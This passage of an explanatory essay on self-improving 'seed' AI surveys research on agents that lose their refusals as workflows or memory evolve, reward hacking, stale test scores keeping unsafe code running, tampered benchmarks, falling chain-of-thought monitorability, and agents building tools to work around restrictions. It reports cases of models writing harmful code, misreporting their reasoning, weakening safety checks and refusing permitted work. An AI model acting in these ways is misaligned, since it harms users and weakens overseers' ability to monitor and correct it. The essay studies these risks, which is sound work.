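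Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) describe the self-training system in the last row in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They put a language model with seven billion weights into a simulated computer network and told it to free up storage space. Whenever its code gained space, the system saved the whole sequence of attempts and later retrained the model on these records. In one series, the model gained an average of 5.2 gigabytes per run before any retraining, 18.1 after the first round and 25.6 after the twelfth. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the first round.

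Dodgson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what people want, can't benefit the system here, because the storage space is a real resource that it could use to preserve itself. This may stop the system from faking its score, but the score may still measure the wrong thing, since people don't generally want an AI that is good at taking over storage. The team also put barriers in the network, partly to see how long the model took to unlearn its refusals to write destructive code.

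Zhang, Yuan and Zhang found that self-improvement usually levels off quickly. Models that revise their answers without outside feedback often stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes make the answers worse. Models that train repeatedly on AI-written text can also lose variety from one generation to the next, which is called model collapse. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, *k* has stayed below 1 in these systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't know how much more it would have improved.

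### Does safe behaviour survive?

None of the benchmarks in the table measures whether an agent refuses harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve at their tasks. In one experiment, the program AFlow spent 20 rounds revising a coding agent's workflow to solve more programming exercises. In another, an agent built on a much larger model spent three rounds collecting strategies from past coding work and storing them in its memory. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code.

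| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After adding a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

In the new workflow, which looked harmless, the agent made three separate attempts at each request and then combined them or chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the last step favoured more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. In one case, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only simulated this by printing a message.

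An agent could lose most of its refusals this way without any change to its model. Suppose it makes three attempts, each with a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always picks an answer over a refusal. If the attempts are independent, the agent refuses only when all three are refusals, which happens 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. This is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence because the real attempts were probably far from independent.

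The caution in the last column was an added instruction. For the workflow, the instruction was to consider safety when combining answers, and for the memory, it was to treat old strategies as references and decide independently. Both instructions helped, but neither returned the agent to its starting level.

Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves declined more gradually, with their answers becoming steadily less safe over 200 training steps. This kind of decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards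 raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

These experiments don't show that self-modification is uniquely dangerous. AFlow is a search program outside the agent, and a human programmer who wrote the same three-attempt workflow might have caused the same loss. The common cause seems to be rewarding performance without checking refusals. Self-modification makes the problem more serious because an agent can make many such changes before anyone checks for damage.

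A fault can also enter through the tests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) shows that a tampered benchmark can lead coding agents to write insecure programs, and that later generations inherit the problem, much as in Thompson's compiler. Tests for inherited faults aren't yet routine. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), another system that edits its own code, ran in isolated containers without network access, but its developers didn't audit the evolved agents for safety.

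### When an old test result keeps a fault alive

A change can also be safe when the system accepts it and become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small programs that check permissions. Each program began correct, and a language model repeatedly edited it to use less computation. One way to save computation is to remember that a user has permission and check again only when the user's own access token changes. This works until somebody introduces delegated permission, which a person higher up can withdraw without changing the token. After a withdrawal, the edited program continues to act without permission, while the original remains correct because it checks every time.

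The researchers introduced new rules of this kind after four rounds of editing. GPT-5.6 Sol had edited the programs in 24 of the 72 series, and 22 of its programs became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did all the original programs.

What happened next depended on which programs the system retested:

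| How the system chose the program to edit | How it chose the program to run | Unsafe at the end, out of 72 | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Retesting only the programs that supplied the next edit did not affect safety, because the system kept running the unsafe ones. In a related experiment with 48 series, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. With old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in place through 100 rounds, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When the system updated its scores, it immediately selected the correct programs.

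Rejecting bad changes wasn't enough either. Some systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, so if the current program has failed too, an unsafe program keeps running. In 14 direct comparisons of such cases, returning to the original program always restored safety, and keeping the current one never did.

Repairs also worked better when they started from the original. The researchers had three language models try to repair 42 faulty programs over six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the faulty versions, compared with only one when they had started again from the original. Most of the difference came from one model, and another repaired all its programs either way.

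This is some of the best direct evidence for keeping a simple first version, which a system can fall back on if its improvements rest on a false assumption. It also shows that a system can stay safe and still gain something from rewriting its code. In the main experiment, which lasted 12 rounds, systems that fully tested each program, or returned to one that still passed, finished with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing. But the researchers supplied correct original programs, exact safety rules and reliable tests. A seed AI's makers might have none of these for a goal such as benefiting people.

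### What the changed code can tell its makers

A readable edit gives people an exact record of what changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's old editing tool overwrote a whole file, while the new version replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once, and otherwise reports an error. A reviewer can see this by comparing the two versions, without knowing why the model proposed the change. In a separate run, an agent raised its score without fixing the fault the score was meant to measure, and the change responsible was visible in its code.

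The record is less useful for predicting what the agent will do. The best SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the same scaffold raised o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%, so the difference depended on how each model used it. Two agents in the same run attempted nearly the same improvement to file editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. Shao and colleagues could read every line of AFlow's workflow, but discovered its effect on refusals only by testing it.

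The code also doesn't show why the model proposed a change. A model could deliberately weaken a safety check and describe the edit as a way to save time, but the same edit might really be meant to save time. Reading the permission programs may do little to reveal the motive, because remembering a permission was a sensible way to save time under the old rules. Asking the model for its reasons isn't enough either, since models can give false accounts of their own reasoning.

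Fixed weights put some limit on what can go wrong. If an agent behaves badly after a change to its scaffold, its makers can restore the old scaffold and the agent will behave as it did before, provided they kept a copy and it hasn't done lasting harm. They can't undo a change in the weights by deleting a few lines, though they can restore an earlier copy of the whole model. But a fixed model may have unwanted tendencies that its first scaffold gave it no chance to act on. A new tool or a longer memory could provide that chance, and the edit that added it might contain nothing suspicious.

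## How much capability does understanding cost?

Developers could try to give a self-editing agent a language model that people can read, but they would probably have to give something up. The readable model might make more mistakes than an opaque one with the same amount of computing, or need a longer or larger training run to match it. Or developers might have enough computing, but people would need extra months to design the system and study each version before building the next.

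A small loss of accuracy can take a large increase in computing to recover. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing used to train it, so each doubling of computing removes about 3.4% of the error. A readable model with 10% more error than an opaque one would then need 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much computing to match it. These figures are invented, but large language models do improve slowly enough with added computing for the general point to apply to them.

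### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a well-known reason to expect that keeping an AI understandable means giving up a lot of capability. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes theirs.

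Many researchers worked on chess programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and neural networks that assume very little about images have replaced them.

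Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years, and building knowledge into a program improves it as much as ten times more computing would. In less than seven years, the same budget buys ten times as much computing, enough to match that improvement without the built-in knowledge. Sutton also observed that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program and make it less able to use extra computing, so by then it may be a hindrance.

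This is an argument against building in knowledge, which isn't quite an argument against understanding. Deep Blue won by search, but its engineers understood it. Sutton also wanted a simple starting point, with only the methods for discovering things built in and the discoveries left to the system. A seed AI designed this way could be small and easy to read. But Sutton thought the contents of minds were "irredeemably complex", much as Hanson thought they were a mass of details, so he wouldn't have expected what the seed learned to be easy to read.

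Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recounts past successes but doesn't measure anything, and it judges every method by performance alone. Sutton says the advantage of relying on computation appears over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, so a team that needs to understand one particular system for a couple of years might still do well with built-in knowledge.

### When three rules are enough

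In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She was writing mainly about data that people have already arranged into meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She argues that a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a deep neural network on such data.

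Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS produced a replacement with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

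For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two systems had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of wrong predictions) + *λ* × (number of rules)

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list can be extremely hard, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

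Short rules also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a form with three has a 3% chance.

The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning method, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Future arrests may also be so hard to predict that no method could do much better than three rules.

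Rudin has better evidence from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. A better algorithm would have learned to reproduce these mistakes, but correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build.

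Sutton and Rudin disagree less than their titles suggest, since they had different data in mind. People have to define and count previous offences before CORELS can start, so they have already done much of the work of finding meaning in the data. A single pixel or a thousandth of a second of sound means nothing by itself. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can add some kinds of interpretability there without losing accuracy.

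A seed AI that learns from text, code and images would mostly face Sutton's kind of data, but parts of it might not. For example, the decision to accept a successor could depend on a few meaningful numbers, such as the successor's test scores and how often it refused harmful requests. A short list of rules might handle those numbers as well as a network would. Most of the difficulty would then be in designing tests whose scores are worth relying on.

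### Setting most of the weights to zero

The most direct measurement of how much capability language models lose when they are made easier to understand comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to a great many others, and researchers suspect that it takes part in many unrelated computations at once. A unit with only a few connections has less opportunity to do this.

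At each step, the training program adjusted the weights as usual, then set all but the largest in each table of weights to zero. It began by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could do the task. It gave every unit an on-off switch, learned which units it could turn off, and fixed those at their average value. The circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

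These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later layer locates the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the network switched off, and removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance.

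Understanding another circuit allowed Gao and colleagues to predict a model's mistake. The model decided whether to close one bracket or two by estimating how deeply the brackets were nested, which it did by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. A seed AI's makers would need to predict far more important mistakes in this way.

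Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the same ratio held for the smallest GPT-2, which takes four days to train, training it on the same machine would take between 400 days and 11 years.

Some of this is waste that better methods might remove, such as the many units that stop contributing anything during training. But much of it comes from the hardware. An H100 graphics processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in other ways, and scattered weights don't form solid blocks. Chips designed for sparse models would help, but Gao and colleagues think even those couldn't match ordinary ones, because connecting scattered weights takes extra space on the chip. They think sparse models are unlikely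 ever to reach the abilities of the best systems.

The tradeoff between a model's ability and its readability depends on the model's size. At a fixed size, having more weights equal to zero makes the model's circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights makes its circuits simpler and its predictions better. So far, researchers have struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even the smallest GPT-2 has more than that.

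The team also needed about one researcher-day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and it had chosen those three because they looked simple. If a useful model had 10,000 such circuits, one person working 250 days a year would need 40 years to interpret them. AI systems could do some of this work, but Gao and colleagues warn that complicated behaviour may need enormous circuits or have no simple description.

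A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which wasn't true of ordinary models. This strengthens the evidence that sparsity makes models easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the capability lost by making them sparse.

Developers might avoid most of the loss of capability by keeping the ordinary model and training a sparse companion for it. Gao and colleagues tried this with *bridges*, which translate between the two models at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest training such companions only on narrow, important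 subjects such as deception. No one has yet shown whether a companion would reason about deception in the same way as the model it copies.

### Turning networks into programs

If researchers could convert a trained network into an ordinary program, they could read the program and keep the network's abilities. Two groups have done this for small networks.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for turning recurrent networks into Python programs. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights and looks for patterns in its internal states. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, for instance, the states formed four tight clusters, which represented two bits, the digit to write down and the digit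 to carry. MIPS then replaces the states with bits or whole numbers, searches for short formulas that connect them, and writes the program.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did something similar for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations resemble what a transformer does, such as selecting earlier positions in a text and combining what is there. Their method translates the whole network into a RASP program, then deletes every part that makes little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning left three lines, which count the characters and choose the one with the highest count.

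| Networks | Tasks | Converted to programs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, by Michaud and colleagues | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Transformers on algorithmic tasks, by Huang and colleagues | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Transformers on formal languages, by Huang and colleagues | 17 | 9 (53%) |

All these tasks are small and exact, such as sorting whole numbers or checking that brackets match. Michaud and colleagues also left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 52% success rate applies only to networks that had mastered their tasks. More encouragingly, MIPS solved 13 tasks that the language model GPT-4 Turbo couldn't. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of the same tasks, solved 30 in total.

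Huang and colleagues counted a program as faithful if it gave the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs. Rudin had objected to such explanations because one that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. For a seed AI, that 10% could include all the cases that matter. Its makers could run the program instead of the network, so that the system was its own explanation, but they would have to accept any loss in performance.

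Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They converted the network into a simple program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which it coped with the longer inputs, but for none of the six on which it didn't. A network that has found a general method may therefore be easier to read than one that relies on a collection of special cases, in which case readability and reliability would partly go together. But Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. It might contain readable programs for particular jobs, such as copying text.

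### Reasoning in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* lets a model work through a problem in many steps, and people can read it in plain language without analyzing the weights. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), people can rely on it for monitoring only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the relevant reasoning appears in the text in a form a monitor can read. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that this monitoring works.

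A chain of thought would be especially useful for a system that edits itself, because it may show the reasons for a change. Developers give up almost nothing to get it at first, since writing out their reasoning improves models' answers. If a less readable way of thinking works better or uses less computing, keeping the reasoning readable means giving up that advantage.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compares large models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason at length. The two can reach about the same ability, but the smaller model is easier to monitor and uses more computing per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing a *monitorability tax*. In an invented example, the large model has 100 billion weights and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one has 25 billion and writes 8,000. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights,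 so the small model uses a quarter as much computing per token but twice as much per answer. The user also waits for eight times as many tokens.

An earlier paper from OpenAI, *CoT Monitoring*, used the same term for whatever developers give up by not training the chain of thought directly.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the research behind OpenAI's comparison, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. But they also take longer to read, even when the extra text only repeats earlier steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore penalizes models for repetition and changes of direction, and also tests whether a weaker model can complete a half-finished piece of reasoning.

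Some research suggests that AI systems could be made easier to understand with little loss of capability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training models on problems with checkable answers can make their reasoning more monitorable, even when that isn't the goal. However, allowing longer contexts during training sometimes reduced this benefit even as performance rose, and reasoning on harder tasks was consistently less monitorable. This is discouraging for a seed AI, because designing its successors would be among its hardest tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that deliberate training can help. Its method made models' safety-related behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning on three benchmarks, and is designed to do so without reducing their useful abilities.

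Developers may also lose readable reasoning by choosing an architecture that lets a model do more of its thinking in internal numbers and less in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that this limits what people can see even if nothing in training encourages the model to hide anything.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The fuller model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. OpenAI had previously found that training at the largest scales then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability much, but that reassurance doesn't extend to Astra.

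OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra behaved better than its predecessor in other evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor did. A model can behave better on average while its makers become less able to check why. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal. It now also monitors Astra whenever outside users have it work with tools, which it says takes significant computing power, though it gives no figure.

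Competition could make it harder to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times and so can do more computation for each word it writes. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models readable gives up the more efficient design, while its rivals can still use it.

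### What a lead can pay for

The further ahead a developer is, the more time it can spend making its system understandable and still finish first. Suppose a developer could finish a system in 18 months at full speed, and its nearest rival will finish a similar one in 24. If building an understandable version takes 25% longer, the developer needs 22.5 months and still finishes six weeks ahead. If it takes 50% longer, the developer needs 27 months and finishes three months behind.

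In general, let *L* be the lead, *D* the time the remaining work would take at full speed, and *s* the factor by which understanding lengthens it. The developer finishes first if *sD* < *D* + *L*, which means

*D* < *L*/(*s* − 1)

The table gives the largest amount of full-speed work that each lead can cover.

| How much longer the work takes | With a 3-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
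| 1.1 times as long | 30 months | 120 months |
| 1.25 times | 12 months | 48 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 10 days | 40 days |
| 100 times | 1 day | 4 days |

The last row shows the low estimate of the delay from making a model fully sparse, assuming the developer has no spare processors and all the extra computing turns into delay. No plausible lead would be long enough to absorb it. A developer with enough money could rent twice as many processors and lose no time, but it can't get a hundred times as many. Studying each version for a few weeks is much more feasible, provided new versions don't come every few days.

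The calculation assumes that the rival works at a constant speed and never catches up by copying. If copying halves a six-month lead, the developer in the first example is only three months ahead, and even a 25% slowdown makes it finish six weeks after the rival. The calculation also leaves out any time that understanding saves. If clearer designs let the developer find faults sooner, and this cuts the slowdown from 25% to 10%, a six-month lead covers 60 months of work instead of 24. Nobody has measured this saving for a seed AI. Proposals such as KANSI help only if their builders don't fall too far behind, so the same calculation applies to them.

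A developer can also choose to understand only part of the system. Suppose understanding makes a piece of work take 100 times as long. If the developer insists on it for 1% of the work, all the work together takes 0.99 + 0.01 × 100, or 1.99, times as long, and a six-month lead covers the delay on what would otherwise be about six months of work. If the developer insists on it for only 0.1%, the work takes about 1.1 times as long, and the same lead covers the delay on about five years of work. The developer would have to know which thousandth of the system is most important to understand and be able to separate it from the rest.

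## Could self-modification be left out, or allowed only by stages?

The makers of a seed AI could avoid much of the work of understanding it by preventing it from changing. They would have only one version to study, and what they learned about it wouldn't go out of date. A less drastic choice is to restrict how it changes, for example by requiring a pause whenever it starts improving quickly, or a person's approval of every new version.

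### An AI built from known algorithms

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes the main proposal for leaving self-modification out. A known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, or KANSI, is a powerful AI that its makers build from algorithms people understand, and that doesn't extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come from hardware, for example a very large computing cluster. The entry imagines one that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. (AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins without modifying itself, but it is a narrow program and not an agent.)

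According to Arbital, such a design would probably make several alignment problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, or whether an AI that examined its own design would choose to keep it. This matters less if the AI won't change its design anyway.

Another is ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to in the AI's representation of the world. An AI built in the eighteenth century might have had the goal of keeping caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, inside a house. It would have had to decide what to do when it learned that no such fluid exists. If the makers understand their system's representation of the world, and that representation changes little, they are more likely to attach the goal to the right part of it and keep the goal attached there.

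A KANSI would also make it easier to limit dangerous abilities. Its designers choose every algorithm, so they can leave some out, such as one for modelling the people who supervise it. Because a KANSI doesn't rewrite itself, it is less likely to add the missing ability later.

In return, the makers give up whatever capability self-improvement would have added. Nobody knows how much that is or how early it would matter, so nobody knows whether a KANSI could be the first AI to reach an important level of ability. Arbital gives this as one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) didn't restrict its research to such designs.

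### When an agent builds its own calculator

An AI intended to be a KANSI might not stay one. People who wanted to do arithmetic differently couldn't rewrite the part of the brain that does it, so they invented calculators. Similarly, an AI that can't change its own code might write a separate program that plans better than it does, then follow that program's advice. Supervisors who checked only the original code would find it unchanged, even though a program they had never examined was making most of the decisions.

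Language-model agents already write tools for themselves. Their makers can hardly forbid this, because an agent that can't write a program to sort a list isn't much use, and there is no sharp line between a program that sorts options and one that chooses among them. Arbital suggests that a KANSI might therefore need either progress on corrigibility (the problem of building an AI that accepts correction and doesn't work around its makers' restrictions) or constant supervision, which would still miss some cases. For example, if an agent writes 1,000 tools a week, 1% of them take over important thinking, and supervisors catch 99% of those, about five a year get through.

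An agent is most tempted to work around its own limits when it thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think, just as people want calculators because they are so bad at long division. Arbital concludes that research on reflective stability is worth doing even for someone who wants a KANSI (a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent), because it could help them design an agent with less reason to work around its limits.

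### Christiano's objection

In comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a ban on self-modification rules out anything distinctive, since he saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing other AI systems. Researchers already build AI with powerful software tools, and he expected those tools to improve until people have nothing useful to add. People might understand the resulting systems better or worse, depending on the tools. He thought someone who could align a KANSI would face much the same problem after letting it modify itself.

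Christiano thought Yudkowsky might be worried that AI systems could become very good at designing capable AI while remaining poor at aligning it. People would then need an alignment method that worked on each new generation without further help from the systems that had designed it. But this difficulty comes from the designers' uneven abilities, and would arise even if the designers weren't AI systems that themselves needed aligning. Refusing the AI systems' help would mean using inefficient AI and persuading everyone else to do the same, which Christiano considered hopeless unless the world became convinced that its situation was extraordinarily dire.

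He also considered an AI that starts building other AIs without permission. He argued that its makers have already lost control by then, because it is doing things they don't want. Self-modification makes the outcome much worse only if the new systems can grow powerful enough to threaten the whole project before anyone reacts.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the kind of scenario that worried him. He compared AI to a rocket that is harder to aim than to fuel. EURISKO had achieved some self-improvement, but Lenat had to handle all the problems of control. Yudkowsky thought it extremely probable that AI algorithms able to create other AI algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment.

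He also said that the builders of a KANSI need to give up only those AI-designed improvements that would make important parts of the system very hard to understand. They can still train a neural network, which could be called self-improvement, because training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. Whether the builders can do without the other improvements depends on their rivals. Yudkowsky had in mind an organisation with plenty of computing power and perhaps a modest lead in algorithms, which could give them up and still keep pace with a smaller competitor.

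Christiano accepted part of this. Researchers can test by experiment whether a new AI is more capable, but they may be able to check its alignment only by consulting a person. This could hold alignment back if AIs worked so fast that human feedback became the main cost, or if they were too advanced for the feedback to mean much. To Christiano, this suggested that people should concentrate on alignment, where they would be relatively more useful, but not that AIs would be no help. He granted that keeping the same design for longer makes alignment easier, but he thought the difference was one of degree. He argued that if people can align one year's AI systems, having those systems help design the next year's doesn't make the new ones much harder to align.

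Another commenter asked how to classify an agent that describes its data using a set of features and keeps replacing them with better ones. It learns a new way of representing the world, but nobody would call this self-modification in the classic sense. Today's language models are also hard to classify. A model with frozen weights is non-self-improving, but the only algorithms known in it are the ones people wrote, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a KANSI's representations to be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts.

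### Claude's work on its successors

In the mid-2010s, Christiano and Yudkowsky had to argue mostly from analogies, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since published figures. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on lines of code, regardless of quality.

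Claude also does some of the research. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

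Claude's judgement about what to try next is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice had been good, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September, based on its own assessment. The journalist Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but didn't operate fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

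These figures support Christiano's first claim. Claude can write the code that trains its successor without changing its own weights, so a rule against self-modification would still allow most of this work. An effective rule would have to cover successors however they are made.

It is therefore more useful to ask, as Yudkowsky does, whether people still understand the algorithms than whether a system edits itself. Anthropic's account of its own work isn't reassuring on this point. The company says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. It has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." People are reading a smaller share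 of the code themselves, though none of this shows that Anthropic has lost track of its training algorithms.

### Has AI doubled the pace?

The case for leaving AI out of AI design also depends on how much this would slow a developer down. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

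Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since reached a higher estimate after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results, which METR published in November 2026. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. But people still directed the work and used the models mainly as research assistants.

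Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

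Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The overall gain could still be much smaller. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the work is done only 1.85 times as fast. Self-reported gains are also often too high.

By the earlier calculation, if giving up AI assistance doubled the time a developer's work took, a six-month lead would cover only work that would have taken six months with AI. The real slowdown might be larger, since Anthropic was already using AI before October 2025, or smaller, since AI didn't cause all of the later acceleration. Either way, it would probably grow as the models improved, and so would the lead that a KANSI's builders need.

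### Can AI align the next AI?

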